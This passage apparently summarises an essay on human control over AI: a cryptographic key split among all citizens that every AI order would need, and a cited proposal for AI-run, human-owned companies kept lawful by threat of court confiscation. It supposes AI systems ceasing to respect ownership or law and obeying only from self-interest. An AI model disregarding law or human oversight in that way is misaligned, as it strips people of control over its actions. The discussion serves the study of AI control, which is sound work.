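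The essay suggests a digital version of the device Trammell and Ho imagine for stopping the machines. Everyone would hold one piece of a cryptographic key that the AI needs for every order. The author isn't sure how to build this. One person must not be able to stop the whole country, but thousands acting together should have real power. The key would also have to be in place before anyone could run the machines without it.

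Legal ownership could also become ineffective if AI systems stopped respecting it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run but people would own. The systems would need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and a court could confiscate the company's assets, so they would have a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it. This could work well while many such companies exist and the state is stronger than any of them. But if the state uses AI to carry out confiscations, the proposal also depends on those systems obeying the court.
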